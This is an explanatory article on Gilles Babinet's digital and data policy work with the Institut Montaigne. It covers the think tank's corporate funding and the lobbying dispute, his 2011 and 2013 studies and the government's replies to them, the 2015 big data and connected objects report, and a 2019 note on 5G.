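# Gilles Babinet's work with the Institut Montaigne on digital and data policy

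## Babinet's role at the Institut Montaigne

Gilles Babinet, born in Paris in 1967, is a French entrepreneur who has worked on digital policy with the Institut Montaigne, a privately funded Paris think tank, since 2011. He has written a study for the institute, co-chaired working groups and contributed to reports on subjects from data to universities. For much of that time he also held public posts advising the French state on digital matters.

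Before his work with the Institut Montaigne, Babinet started companies in construction (Escalade Industrie) and in design and consulting (Absolut), then Musiwave, which supplied music to mobile phone operators. The American company Openwave bought Musiwave in January 2006 for $139 million, according to IW3C2's 2012 conference biography, *Gilles Babinet*; his own site gives the price as €139 million.

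In April 2011, Gilles Babinet became the first president of the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), the advisory council on digital matters that the government was then setting up. He stayed for fourteen months. In 2012, Fleur Pellerin, the minister for digital affairs, named him France's Digital Champion, to represent the country on digital questions before the European Commission. He returned to the CNNum as vice-president in 2018 and became its co-president in 2021. The biography on his own site also lists seats on the boards of the consultancy EY, from 2013 to June 2019, and of the foundation of the electricity company EDF, as well as work advising the heads of several large companies.

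### How the institute works

Claude Bébéar, founder of the insurer Axa, created the Institut Montaigne at the end of 2000 as a non-profit association. Companies provide almost all of its funding. The institute's activity report *Analyser. Débattre. Agir* (2019) records 181 member companies and a budget of €6.5 million. Two years later the budget was €7.5 million, the largest published figure among the ten think tanks compared in *Think tanks*, a critical report by the Observatoire des multinationales, a French group that monitors big companies.

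Institut Montaigne's *Membership* page lists a yearly company fee of €21,000, €37,000 or €68,000, depending on turnover, and a company can deduct 60% of the fee from its corporation tax. Members gain access to policy debates and can take part in working groups. The institute now has more than 200 members, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft France, Orange and Capgemini, which all have a direct stake in digital policy.

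The institute distinguishes between reports, which working groups produce, and studies, which one or more experts write. A working group has a chair and a rapporteur, often from outside the institute's staff, and it interviews people who know the subject. *Le défi numérique* (2011), a report on France's digital competitiveness, is a fair example. The economist Michel Volle chaired its group of fifteen, and Frédéric Créplet, head of a consultancy, was rapporteur. The members included employees of IBM France, Microsoft France and Air France-KLM, as well as academics and an official from the finance ministry. The group interviewed some of the people best placed to act on its proposals, including a serving minister who had previously run the digital portfolio, the government's secretary-general, a member of parliament, and managers from the telecoms operators Orange and SFR.

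The institute vouches for the rigour and editing of its publications but leaves authors responsible for their opinions. It then openly promotes the recommendations to public decision-makers. In 2019 it organised 130 events, 106 of them for members only. When it published a survey of French regions that February, it held a breakfast with the survey's authors on the 19th and another on the 20th with Julien Denormandie, the minister for cities and housing.

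### The publications of 2011

Babinet's work with the institute began with a three-page paper, *Notre pays a tout pour devenir un grand de l'Internet* ("Our country has everything it needs to become an internet power"). In it, Babinet (2011) argued that French politicians of every party had neglected the most promising part of the economy. The newspaper *Les Echos* ran the text on 4 April, and the institute issued it on 19 May under his new title of CNNum president.

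He started from a McKinsey study, commissioned by Google, that credited internet companies with 700,000 direct jobs in France and a quarter of the country's growth, and forecast another 450,000 jobs by 2015. He wrote that these companies paid above the average for their sectors, exported more and moved little work abroad, but conceded that the jobs were concentrated in Paris and that few went to women. Governments had meanwhile spent money on subsidised jobs, a VAT cut for restaurants and support for carmakers, while treating the internet mainly as something to tax. He noted that the minister responsible for the internet was also responsible for nuclear power, which kept him busy that spring.

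He asked for seven measures:

- university courses that train people for internet jobs;
- many more partnerships between companies, universities and public research centres, on the model of Stanford's links with Google and Cisco;
- large clusters where internet companies could settle together;
- a law allowing any civil servant to publish public data online, unless the data were personal or touched national security;
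- a single ministry for the internet, higher education and research, on the lines of Japan's former industry ministry, MITI;
- protection for venture capital funds, whose money from banks the new Basel III capital rules threatened;
- a redesign of the research tax credit and of the tax status for young innovative companies, so that internet firms gained and many IT service companies lost their eligibility.

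The paper offers little evidence. The McKinsey study is its only referenced source, and the comparisons on pay and exports come without figures. Babinet closed by predicting that the measures would create far more than 450,000 jobs, but he offered no calculation. He was also an investor in the sector, and the last two measures would have helped companies like those he had backed. The proposal on public data holds up best. It is specific and would have cost little, and Babinet returned to open data (public data released for anyone to use free of charge) throughout his later work.

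*Le défi numérique* appeared the same month. Babinet wrote the foreword, and the institute thanks him for his contribution, but he was not a member of the working group. In the foreword he repeats much of the newspaper argument and adds three uses of digital tools in public services: online teaching to reduce failure in primary schools, remote monitoring to lower the cost of health care, and open data to speed up reform of the state.

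The report's nine proposals are the group's, and at least one fits awkwardly with Babinet's own views. He had just complained about new taxes on the internet, while the group wanted France to levy corporation tax on foreign companies that sold through a website running on a server in France. Other proposals included compulsory teaching on information systems in higher education, a half-yearly set of digital indicators, and regional offices for the CNIL, the data protection authority. The third proposal, which concerned Babinet directly, was for the CNNum to steer the digital part of the Investissements d'avenir, the state's large investment programme, and to draft an industrial plan for the sector every year. Babinet was president of the CNNum, then a few weeks old, and signed the foreword with that title, so readers could see his connection to the council that the report wanted to give more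 power.

The third publication, Institut Montaigne's *De la naissance à la croissance* (June 2011), examines why French companies so seldom grow to medium size. France had 4,195 companies with between 250 and 5,000 employees, compared with more than 10,000 in Germany. The credits list Babinet as one of nineteen members of the working group. Arnaud Vaissié, head of the medical assistance company International SOS and a member of the institute's steering committee, chaired the group, and a colleague from the same company was rapporteur. The paper's proposals include public money to match private investment in technology companies and a yearly three-day cut in the time large companies take to pay their bills. The credits don't link any particular proposal to Babinet.

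### His contributions and his title

The table below lists the publications linked to Babinet. His roles for 2011 come from each document's credits, and those for 2013, 2015 and 2017 come from his own site. The journal Revue Politique et Parlementaire also described him as having led the 2013 study when it interviewed him about three years later. "Contributor" means that his exact role is unclear, as it is for *Innovation: France's Got Talent*, which he lists among his contributions on his site without describing what he did.

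| Date | Publication | Subject | Babinet's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2011 | *Notre pays a tout pour devenir un grand de l'Internet* | Internet companies and jobs | Author |
| May 2011 | *Le défi numérique* | Digital competitiveness | Author of the foreword; outside the working group |
| June 2011 | *De la naissance à la croissance* | Growth of small companies | Working-group member |
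| March 2013 | *Pour un « New Deal » numérique* | Innovation, the state, health and education | Author |
| April 2015 | *Big data et objets connectés* | Data and connected objects | Working-group co-chair |
| About 2017 | A paper on digital sovereignty | Control over data and technology | Author, by his own account in parliament |
| June 2017 | *Enseignement supérieur et numérique* | Universities | Working-group co-chair |
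| March 2018 | *Protection sociale : une mise à jour vitale* | Social protection | Contributor |
| May 2019 | *L'Europe et la 5G* | Mobile networks | Supervisor |
| April 2020 | *Internet : le péril jeune ?* | Young people online | Contributor |
| 2021 | *Innovation: France's Got Talent* | Start-ups, research and skills | Contributor |

It is unclear when Babinet became the institute's digital adviser. The 2011 credits list his companies and his CNNum post but no title at the institute. Dunod's *Gilles Babinet*, a publisher's note from his years as CNNum vice-president, describes him as the institute's adviser on digital questions, so he had the role by 2021 at the latest. His own site uses the looser term "digital expert" and gives no starting date.

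Babinet's position at the Institut Montaigne in 2026 is uncertain. The latest dated evidence of the link is a 2025 speaker biography, RAISE Summit's *Gilles Babinet*, which says he has worked with the institute for over ten years. The institute itself may have changed. Lanez (2025), in *La Convalescence sans fin de l'Institut Montaigne*, described its fading visibility and a string of departures.

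### Who pays, and the institute's reply

Critics object that the institute's proposals reflect the interests of the companies that finance it. Researchers at the Observatoire des multinationales found that all fourteen members of the institute's steering committee worked for large companies or advised them, and that eight had also held senior public posts. They quote the institute's honorary president, Bernard de La Rochefoucauld, who said in 2011 that member companies probably hoped for a better business climate if politicians took up the institute's ideas. The influence they describe is mostly indirect: companies can affect which subjects reach the public debate and which options look reasonable, without having to dictate conclusions. The researchers say they are not judging the quality of think tanks' work or the integrity of the people who do it.

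The political side of the objection concerns the institute's ties to Emmanuel Macron. Laurent Bigorgne, the institute's director at the time, contributed to Macron's presidential campaign from 2016. Once in government, Macron's team gave Bigorgne a seat on a committee preparing the reform of the state. Macron twice received the heads of several think tanks, including the institute's, at the Élysée in 2019 and 2020 to discuss how to reorganise the state. The director of a rival think tank remarked that neither of the two previous presidents had invited them in this way. These contacts are good evidence that the institute had access to Macron, but they don't show that any given proposal succeeded because of that access.

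The institute bases its reply on its rules. Its *Charte éthique* (2023) limits each member company's contribution to 1.2% of the budget (the limit was 2% in 2011) and reserves decisions about what the institute works on for its governing bodies. Outside contributors must declare their other affiliations every year and sign an undertaking on conflicts of interest. Staff review every text, and sometimes an external committee does too. The institute also refuses studies that a company pays for directly, as its critics acknowledge.

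These rules protect the institute well against dependence on a single funder. The highest membership fee is about 0.9% of the 2021 budget, so the institute could lose any one company without much trouble. The rules do less about interests that many members share. If Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each paid the top rate, they would together provide under 4% of that budget, but dozens of other members could share a dislike of heavier taxes or stricter data rules. The limit also applies only to money, and nothing in the charter restricts the research that a member company may do for a report. The consultancy Accenture is a member, and the institute gathered the data for *Innovation: France's Got Talent* in partnership with it.

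In 2022 and January 2023 the HATVP, France's transparency authority for public life, asked the Institut Montaigne to join the national register of lobbyists or else report its contacts with public officials. The institute refused and went to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, according to the Conseil d'État's *Décision du 14 octobre 2024* (2024). It won on the main point when the judges annulled the part of the authority's guidelines that treated think tanks as lobbyists on principle. According to the court's press release, *On principle, think tanks cannot be considered lobbyists* (2024), regular contact with decision-makers is not enough to make a research body a lobbyist. A think tank can still count as one, but the authority must now look at how each is funded and governed and how it carries out its work, according to HATVP's *Bilan des déclarations d'activités 2024*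 (2025). Transparency International France's *Proposition de question écrite* (2025), a draft question for a member of parliament to put to the government, sought a change to the decree behind the register.

### Several posts at once

The register matters here because a record of meetings is one of the few things that could show how an idea travelled from the institute to a ministry. Babinet's several roles make this hard to trace otherwise. If a minister adopts a measure that Babinet earlier defended in an institute report, the minister may have read the report. The idea may equally have come through the CNNum, whose job was to advise the government, through Babinet's work as Digital Champion, or from a ministry official who mentioned it to the institute's working group. In every case an observer sees a report followed by a policy. The subjects of his work also overlapped. During his first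 presidency the CNNum concentrated on online education, the funding of innovation and open data, all of which he was also promoting through the institute.

A parliamentary hearing on digital sovereignty on 6 May 2021 shows how hard it was to keep Babinet's roles separate. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2021), he attended as CNNum co-president and Digital Champion. Asked about sovereignty, he mentioned the paper he had written for the Institut Montaigne four years before, noted that the CNNum had not yet taken a position, and said he would speak "à titre personnel" (in a personal capacity). He disagreed with both the CNIL and the Conseil d'État over the Health Data Hub, the national platform for health data, arguing that people should be free to use the largest cloud providers after weighing the risks. Although he was careful to separate his roles, the deputies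 had invited him because of his public posts, and he had developed the view he gave them at least partly at a think tank. The institute's charter, which came two years later, would require him to declare such posts to the institute but does not oblige it to publish the declaration.

The CNNum no longer exists. The minister Clara Chappaz announced its successor, the National Council for AI and Digital Technology, at the VivaTech trade fair on 12 June 2025, according to *Gilles Babinet*, a page on the news site ActuIA. *Gilles Babinet*, his staff page at the business school HEC Paris, describes him as a member of the French National Generative AI Committee.

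## The 2013 study on a digital New Deal and the government's answers

Two years after his newspaper article, Babinet covered many of the same topics in a footnoted study of nearly fifty pages. *Pour un « New Deal » numérique* (Babinet, 2013) makes ten proposals on business, the state, education and health. Its cover is dated February 2013, but Babinet's site lists it under March. He worked on it with Frédéric Créplet, the rapporteur of *Le défi numérique*. Neelie Kroes, the European commissioner behind the Digital Champions programme, wrote the foreword.

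The institute lists fifteen people interviewed for the study. Five worked for Google, Microsoft, IBM or Cisco, and six for the state or the CNIL. Babinet praises two members of the institute, Microsoft for its student competition, start-up programme, model classroom and online magazine, and Cisco for its training academy. The proposals don't obviously favour either company. One, a public portal where small firms could subscribe to online software, was meant partly to reduce American companies' hold on that market.

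### The diagnosis

Babinet's main claim is that France was getting less out of digital technology than its competitors. He writes that digital technology accounted for 26% of growth in France between 1980 and 2008, compared with 27% in the United Kingdom, 32% in Germany and 37% in the United States. These figures, from the research institute Coe-Rexecode, support only part of the claim. France trails Britain by a single point, and the German figure covers a different period because its data start in 1991. The gap with the United States is large, however, and is consistent with Babinet's figures for investment in digital technology, which had been 1.7% of GDP in France over the previous five years, compared with 2.5% to 3% in the United States.

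According to Babinet, young French companies faced a shortage of funding after founders had used up the money they could raise locally and before venture capital funds would consider them. In other countries, much of that gap is filled by business angels, wealthy individuals who invest their own money and often their experience. France had 4,000 of them on the most favourable count, compared with 50,000 in Britain, which has about the same population, and more than 265,000 in the United States. France did have funds for companies that were already growing, as well as public money for innovation. In 2008 it gave a bigger tax subsidy per euro of research than any other country, and Babinet counts seven kinds of public body and fund that a young company might apply to, in addition to various tax breaks.

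The example he admires most is Yozma, an Israeli programme launched in 1993 with $100 million of public money. The state set up ten funds with private managers and let them buy out its share at a reduced price, so managers who picked good companies kept most of the gains. By the time the state withdrew completely in 1998, seven of the ten had bought out the state's share.

### Tax and clusters

The first of the ten proposals, none of which copies Yozma, is to create a new legal status, the "growth company", with simpler and lighter taxation for founders, investors and employees. In a footnote, Babinet suggests a total rate of 20% on capital gains from selling shares, and 0% for investors organised as venture funds. France had tried something similar in 2006 for small firms nicknamed "gazelles", but only those whose payroll had grown by at least 15% two years running could qualify. Babinet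 thought this criterion too narrow, but he doesn't set out what should replace it or estimate how much tax the state would lose. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the status would have drawn in new investors or mostly rewarded people who would have invested anyway.

The second part of the same proposal would have raised tax on foreign platforms. A country can normally tax a multinational's profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" on its territory. The OECD, the group of rich countries that writes the model rules, defined this as a fixed physical installation. A company that serves French users from data centres abroad may not have one in France. Babinet quotes an estimate that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon paid an average of €4 million a year in corporation tax when they could have owed about €500 million under French rules. The estimate comes from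 an opinion that the CNNum issued in February 2012, when he was its president.

His remedy was a "virtual permanent establishment", which France would promote in negotiations at the OECD. It works in two steps:

- a company that regularly and systematically processes data from users in a country counts as established there, whether or not it has equipment on the ground;
- agreed criteria then determine what share of its profit comes from those users, and the country taxes that share.

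The reasoning is that users create value without being paid for it, because the data they produce improve the service and help to sell advertising. This is a better design than taxing companies according to where their servers are, as *Le défi numérique* had proposed, because a company can easily move its servers abroad but not its French users. The second step is much harder than the first, though, and the study leaves the criteria to the negotiators. Babinet credits the idea to a report on digital taxation that Nicolas Colin and Pierre Collin had delivered to the government that January. Colin was also one of the people interviewed for the study.

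France had 71 official *pôles de compétitivité*, local clusters of companies, universities and laboratories, eleven of them in information technology. The state had spent €1.5 billion on the clusters between 2009 and 2012, and they produced about 1.5% of French patents and 5% of new innovative companies. Babinet blamed this low output on dividing the money among too many clusters. He wanted two to four of them to specialise in digital technology combined with an existing French strength, such as aerospace or biotechnology, and to have more experienced entrepreneurs on their governing bodies.

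### The state and the schools

In the second chapter, Babinet attributes the slow progress of digital administration mainly to the culture of French public bodies, which were hierarchical, secretive and divided into departments that did not share information. He cites a survey in which only 27% of French officials thought the government should encourage the opening of public data, compared with 70% in Sweden. But the survey covered 180 officials in six countries. If they were evenly divided, about thirty were French, and the 27% could represent just eight people. The British cost estimates he cites are more useful. The British government estimated that an online transaction cost a fiftieth as much as the same service face to face, and that moving central government services online would save £1.7 billion to £1.8 billion a year.

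The study proposes requiring schools for senior officials, including the École nationale d'administration (ENA), to teach digital technology, and training local councillors in it as a priority. The state would open more of its data, above all on health and education, and offer secure online identification. It would also act as a "platform", providing interfaces through which outside programs could exchange data with its own. Local authorities would share software through a common app store instead of each paying for its own payroll or social aid program. An authority that developed a new application would earn part of the revenue when others used it.

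In a box separate from the ten proposals, Babinet suggests paying some social benefits in a form that recipients could spend only on their intended purpose, such as home help for an elderly person. He says this could save 10% to 15% of the sums involved but gives no source for the figure. One of the people interviewed was a director at Edenred France, a prepaid voucher company.

Babinet treated education most carefully. He admitted there was no proof that digital tools improved pupils' results, because nobody had run rigorous trials on large enough samples. He therefore called for independent evaluation of every digital programme in schools, and for spending on online applications that pupils could use on devices they already had. He was more enthusiastic about digital technology in higher education, and described a Stanford course on artificial intelligence that 160,000 people joined online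 in 2011, of whom 7,000 ended up at least as good as the hundred or so students in the room. Yet he proposed only university chairs combining digital technology with other subjects, and a role for trade bodies in telling universities which skills companies needed.

### The patient record

The last proposal concerns the DMP, the electronic patient record France launched in 2004. It was meant to let any doctor see a patient's history, allergies and operations. The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, reported that by July 2012 the state had opened 158,000 records and spent €210 million, about €1,300 per record. Including the cost of introducing the system in hospitals, the total was €500 million. Babinet knew that other countries had done no better. Britain, for example, had suspended its project in 2010 after it overran a budget of £12.7 billion.

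Babinet asked for the DMP to exchange information with the software doctors already used. He also asked for an end to "double masking", which let patients hide an item in their record and also hide that they had done so. Doctors therefore couldn't know whether a record was complete, and Babinet considered this one of the main reasons they ignored the DMP. The institute had already made the point in a November 2010 note.

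Safety is a strong argument for the change, since a doctor who doesn't know about a drug may prescribe another that reacts badly with it. But Babinet also cites a survey in which more than half of French patients said they would keep information from their doctor to protect their privacy. He takes this as an argument for the DMP, though it could equally support masking, because patients who can't hide an entry may refuse the record or say less during the consultation. A compromise would let patients hide an item but show the doctor that something was missing. The proposal's wording is compatible with this, but Babinet doesn't discuss it.

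### Le Fur's questions

On 21 May 2013 Marc Le Fur, an opposition deputy from Brittany, published at least eight written questions to the digital minister, Fleur Pellerin, each asking whether the government would adopt one of the study's proposals. All eight begin with the same passage, which takes its job and GDP figures almost word for word from the study's introduction. Le Fur groups the proposals under headings that match those in the Institut Montaigne's two-page summary. This is clear evidence that the institute's material shaped his questions.

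Le Fur (2013) also asked about the Colin and Collin tax report that day, in *Question écrite n° 27061*, and he filed *Question écrite n° 27063* about the government's own digital plans.

The government never answered four of the eight questions. These four covered all the economic proposals: the growth company and the OECD talks (Le Fur's *Question écrite n° 27050*, 2013), support for French entrepreneurs abroad (*Question écrite n° 27051*), the specialised clusters (*Question écrite n° 27052*), and the software portal for small firms (*Question écrite n° 27053*). The Assemblée withdrew them on 20 June 2017, when the parliamentary term ended.

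The ministry of higher education gave the first reply on 5 November 2013, answering Le Fur's *Question écrite n° 27057* on digital skills. It cited France université numérique (FUN), a new national platform for online courses, and talks with Syntec, the digital industry's trade body. It also promised an online course to attract young people to web careers. It didn't address the university chairs Le Fur had asked about.

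On 24 December the economy and finance ministry answered Le Fur's *Question écrite n° 27054* on training. It wrote that the ENA was gradually adding sessions on digital issues with the SGMAP, the government's modernisation office. The ministry didn't say whether the sessions would be compulsory, as Babinet wanted, and didn't mention local councillors.

The interior ministry rejected the app store on 11 March 2014 in its reply to Le Fur's *Question écrite n° 27055*. It said that the law did not allow the state to impose a way of managing software on local authorities, which run their own affairs, and that many of them already shared programs through associations. The first objection doesn't address Babinet's proposal, because he had asked for a strong incentive, as Le Fur's question accurately stated. The second is more damaging, because it means that part of what the study proposed already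 existed.

### What became of the DMP

The ministry of social affairs took almost fifteen months to answer Le Fur's *Question écrite n° 27058* on the patient record (DMP). On 12 August 2014 it reported that 473,493 records were open as of 4 July. That was three times the number in the 2012 audit, but many were empty or held a single document. The ministry conceded that the DMP had not met the hopes of 2004 and announced a relaunch. The "personal" record would become a "shared" one, aimed first at elderly people and patients with chronic illnesses. The national health insurance fund would take it over from the agency running it, and a health bill would put the changes into law.

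The minister's reply doesn't mention double masking, the most specific demand in Babinet's proposal, possibly because Le Fur had left it out of his question. He had asked only about learning from other countries and connecting the DMP to existing software.

The health law of 26 January 2016 confirmed the new name and the transfer to the insurance fund. Patients kept the right to hide information from health professionals, but their regular doctor gained access to the whole record, which met part of the concern about safety. Since 2022 the DMP has been part of Mon espace santé, an online health account that the state opens for everyone with public health insurance unless they object. Automatic opening, which the 2013 study had not proposed, solved the low enrolment that had persisted since the record's launch.

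### Did the study influence the government?

Several policies in the replies resemble Babinet's proposals, but the dates make it hard to credit him with them. In its answer on training, the economy ministry referred to digital measures that ministers had adopted at a meeting in December 2012, two months before the study appeared. Babinet himself notes that twelve of the fifty decisions taken there concerned digital technology. On the relaunch of the DMP, the ministry cited the audit of July 2012, which Babinet had also used, and said that the minister had ordered a review of the project's failures as soon as she took office.

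The government also published a full digital plan in the same month as the study, the Premier ministre's *Feuille de route du Gouvernement sur le numérique* (2013), dated 28 February. It already included FUN and an agreement with Syntec on new skills, so neither could have been a response to Le Fur. It also promised debates on opening health and education data, a plan for secure digital identity by June, and French support at the OECD for a virtual permanent establishment. On this last point it refers to the January tax report that Babinet also credits. In 2019 France instead introduced its own 3% tax on certain revenues of large digital companies, which avoids the question of where their profits arise.

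The government's roadmap differs from the study on clusters and the DMP. Babinet wanted two to four specialised clusters, but ministers announced digital districts in fifteen towns or areas. The roadmap's health section includes funding for hospital systems and local care networks but no mention of the DMP.

The study could still have had an influence through conversation. Jérôme Filippini, the head of the SGMAP, was interviewed for it, and his office later helped the ENA with its new sessions. The idea may have passed from Babinet to Filippini or the other way round. Ministers also had many other reports to draw on. Writing about the government's plan, the consultant Olivier Ezratty (2013) remarked on the impressive quantity available to them, and listed the Institut Montaigne's alongside those of the finance inspectorate and the trade bodies. It seems most likely that the study added weight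 to ideas already circulating in the administration, and that its more original proposals, such as the growth company and the concentrated clusters, failed to persuade the ministers who were asked about them.

When the Revue Politique asked Babinet some three years later whether public administration had improved, he said there had been progress, but it was too slow. He pointed out that France had slipped two places in the European Commission's digital index in 2015, to 16th out of 28, and had fallen from 3rd to 10th in an international ranking of open data because users still had to pay for important company, property and map data. These rankings compare countries with one another, so France could have improved and still fallen.

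Babinet put most of the blame on politicians, who in his view neither understood the subject nor wanted to share power. He said that in some meetings he was still explaining the basics a third of the way through. He praised only the public consultation on the digital bill of Axelle Lemaire, Pellerin's successor, in which nearly 20,000 people took part. He added that the only foolish parts of the bill were those that members of parliament had put back in afterwards.

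## Data, connected objects and 5G: the 2015 report and the 2019 note

Babinet's next large project for the institute covered where data comes from, what it is worth and who may use it. Institut Montaigne's *Big data et objets connectés* (2015) runs to more than 200 pages and makes thirteen proposals on big data (very large data sets and the tools for storing and analysing them) and connected objects (physical devices that collect data and send it over a network).

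Babinet co-chaired the nine-member working group with Robert Vassoyan, head of the French branch of the American network equipment maker Cisco. The other members were a second Cisco executive, two consultants from A.T. Kearney, an executive from the outdoor advertising company JCDecaux, a researcher from the CNRS, the national research centre, an employee of the CNIL and a senior civil servant. The civil servant and one of the consultants were the rapporteurs. The credits don't show who wrote which chapter, so no passage can be attributed to Babinet specifically, though he shares responsibility for the whole text.

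### From sensors to value

The group's argument begins with sensors. A bracelet that counts steps, or a meter that records hourly electricity use, produces data about things that nobody had measured continuously before. Raw readings are of little use until someone analyses them, for example to repair a machine before it breaks down. The group compares data to crude oil, which needs refining, and connected objects to the cars and chemical plants that made oil important. The comparison is loose, because cars burn oil while connected objects mostly supply data. The group also concedes that people can reuse data, unlike oil.

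All of this depends on people accepting the sensors. In a 2014 poll that the group cites, seven people in ten worried about security flaws in connected devices. Companies were hesitant too, and only 17% of French firms had started to use big data. The group blamed hidden sensors and unclear processing, and wanted companies to show "loyalty" to their users. For example, a company would breach this loyalty if it sold a user's step count to an insurer without consent, because the user had shared the data for another purpose.

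The group's main technical remedy was the API, an interface through which one program requests data from another. An organisation with an API can answer individual queries without handing over its whole database, and can cut off anyone who misuses the data. Twitter, for instance, used its API contracts to make partner companies delete tweets that users had deleted.

This control ends once someone has copied the data. In 2018 the public learned that an app developer had used Facebook's API to collect information on up to 87 million people and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Closing the API could not retrieve those copies. The group was right about another danger, that platforms offer generous access while they are growing and restrict it later, as Twitter did when it ended free access to its API in 2023.

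### How A.T. Kearney reached €138 billion

A.T. Kearney's consultants estimated that connected objects and big data could be worth €74 billion a year to the French economy in 2020, or 3.6% of GDP, and €138 billion in 2025, or about 7%. They added up three kinds of gain:

| € billion a year | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity | 30 | 64 |
| Household savings | 24 | 42 |
| Time saved and spent on paid work | 20 | 32 |
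| **Total** | **74** | **138** |
| Purchases of connected equipment (not in the total) | 15 | 23 |

The consultants left out equipment purchases because households and companies must buy the equipment to obtain the gains, and adding both would count some of the value twice. The Institut Montaigne summary also separates the two. However, the full report's contents page gives €88 billion for 2020 and €162 billion for 2025. Adding the purchases back produces €89 billion and €161 billion, so the figures on the contents page are probably earlier totals that included them.

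For most uses, the consultants multiplied a known cost by the share they thought connected objects could save. For road accidents, for example, they used official figures that attributed 63% of accidents to speeding, alcohol, drugs or failure to give way. They assumed that a connected car would prevent all of these, and that 30% of cars would be connected by 2020. Accidents would then fall by about 20%, saving €4.4 billion of the €22 billion they cost each year. With 60% of cars connected in 2025, the saving would double.

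The value of free time depends on a bolder assumption. Connected appliances were supposed to save each person nearly five hours of housework a week, or about 250 hours a year. The consultants assumed that people would spend 2.5% of this time on paid work, and valued each hour at €54, the average GDP per hour worked in France. The result is about €340 per person, or €20 billion for 60 million people, which matches the consultants' upper figure for housework. This figure holds only if employers want the extra hours and each one produces as much as an average hour.

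The consultants published many of their assumptions, so readers can check their estimates. But the worked examples cover only about €83 billion of the €117 billion they expected in 2025 from the four largest areas: housing, transport, health, and a group combining industry, logistics and electricity. Some of the inputs are also weak. For example, the claim that devices such as connected pillboxes could cut the cost of missed medication by 80% comes from an article in an e-health publication.

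The €138 billion total is also a gross figure, with no losses deducted. The group writes that connected objects would mostly replace existing activities, that less waste would mean fewer jobs in production and distribution, and that companies could easily move many of the new jobs abroad.

France's national accounts don't isolate the effect of connected objects, so the total can't be checked directly, but some of its parts can be compared with what happened. The consultants expected smart meters to cover 75% of the electricity network by 2020, and the network operator had installed about 90% of them by the end of 2021. They also expected connected cars to reduce accidents by 40% by 2025. Road deaths in mainland France fell roughly 6%, from 3,384 in 2014 to about 3,200 in 2024. The EU has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, but drivers can override it, and ordinary cars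 still don't prevent drunk drivers from starting them.

The forecast was therefore better on equipment than on behaviour, and the report describes a trial that should have made the group more cautious. From 2012, the electricity network operator ERDF offered 1,116 social housing tenants near Lyon a website showing their smart meter readings. Only 216 logged on, and 40% of those said they had reduced their consumption, or about 8% of all the tenants in the trial. The group acknowledged that the results were hard to apply to the whole population, but still assumed a 10% cut in household energy spending in its estimate.

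### Health data

Health had the largest potential gain in 2025, at €35 billion. The group wanted French medicine to do more to prevent illness, since prevention accounted for only about 2% of health spending in 2013. Large-scale monitoring of blood sugar, for example, could help find the 500,000 to 800,000 people in France who had diabetes without knowing it. The group was more cautious about fitness bracelets and similar products, whose benefit to public health nobody had yet demonstrated.

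France already had plenty of health data, but different bodies held it in separate databases, often designed for paying bills. Other records, including the health booklets that recorded vaccinations, existed only on paper. About 20 million people received the hepatitis B vaccine between 1994 and 1996. The vaccine later became controversial, but researchers could not use the paper booklets for a systematic follow-up.

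Linking databases would help researchers find the causes of disease, but it would also make individuals easier to identify. The group wanted patients to give their consent and a trusted third party to manage the links. It admired the American "blue button", which lets patients download their own records and choose who sees them. It also recognised that epidemiologists need data on whole populations, which they can't get if each patient decides separately. The group therefore asked for a French blue button and also for the national health insurance fund to open its data to outsiders who signed a simple research protocol.

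The health law of January 2016 opened this data to research in the public interest, but banned its use to market health products or adjust insurance premiums. The government had already proposed opening health data in the bill it presented in October 2014, six months before the report. The law also made the social security number the national health identifier. The CNIL had accepted the number's use in health care in 2013. Patients can now consult and share their documents through Mon espace santé.

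### The proposals and the new data laws

The thirteen proposals fall into four groups:

- **Companies:** every public investment would include a digital component worth 10% of its value, larger companies would appoint chief digital officers, and industries would share data platforms;
- **Security and trust:** APIs would carry a European label and follow common legal rules (a "bedrock of trust" in the English summary, Institut Montaigne's *Big Data and the Internet of Things* (2015)), and people would gain a right to move their data between services;
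- **Governance and French influence:** the prime minister's office would take charge of digital innovation, technical standards and radio spectrum, and France would coordinate its positions with Germany;
- **Training:** schools for senior officials would make digital courses compulsory, and companies would have to employ a minimum number of people with doctorates, or studying for one, to receive the research tax credit.

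The 10% rule is the most questionable of these. In the group's example, a town could not replace its street lighting unless it also installed a platform for at least two other services, such as parking and waste collection. This would encourage towns to buy equipment they might not need. France never adopted the rule. The group also suggested a permanent committee on digital affairs in the Assemblée nationale, but the Assemblée already had eight permanent committees, the most the French constitution allows each chamber.

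The institute timed the report to come out before two major laws, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a French digital bill. Data portability is the clearest match between the report and what followed. The group wanted people to be able to move their data from one service to another without obstruction. Article 20 of the GDPR, adopted in 2016, gives them almost exactly this right, and the French digital law of October 2016 created a similar one for consumers. But the European Commission had already put portability in its first draft of the GDPR in January 2012, so the group was supporting an existing proposal.

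The GDPR right to data portability covers data that people have provided to a company, so it is debatable whether it includes data recorded by a machine. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has allowed users of connected products to obtain the data their devices generate and have it sent to another company, such as an independent repairer.

The group also thought that the law should judge data by its use, not its type, and check compliance afterwards instead of requiring permission in advance. The GDPR abolished most prior declarations and made companies responsible for proving that they comply, but it kept special protection for certain types of data, including health data, which organisations may process only under listed exceptions. That protection seems reasonable, since a patient can't undo the harm once an employer or insurer has seen a diagnosis.

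Businesses also wanted a middle category between personal and anonymous data. If a company replaces names with codes but keeps the list matching codes to names, the data are "pseudonymised" and someone can still trace them to individuals. The group reported that the CNIL and its European counterparts were reluctant to give such data a separate legal status, because dishonest companies could use that status to escape the rules. The GDPR treats pseudonymised data as personal, in line with the authorities' position.

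The issue came back in September 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data may not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. In November the Commission proposed writing a similar principle into the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus", a package to simplify digital law. European data protection authorities urged legislators in February 2026 to reject this change, with an objection much like the one the group had recorded in 2015.

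### The 2019 note on 5G

In May 2019, the institute published a note on the networks that carry this data, written by four partners at the audit and consulting firm Mazars under Babinet's supervision. *L’Europe et la 5G* (Messas, Luponis and colleagues, 2019) warns that Europe could become dependent on Chinese network equipment and American cloud services. The credits list Babinet as the institute's digital adviser, so he held that title by May 2019.

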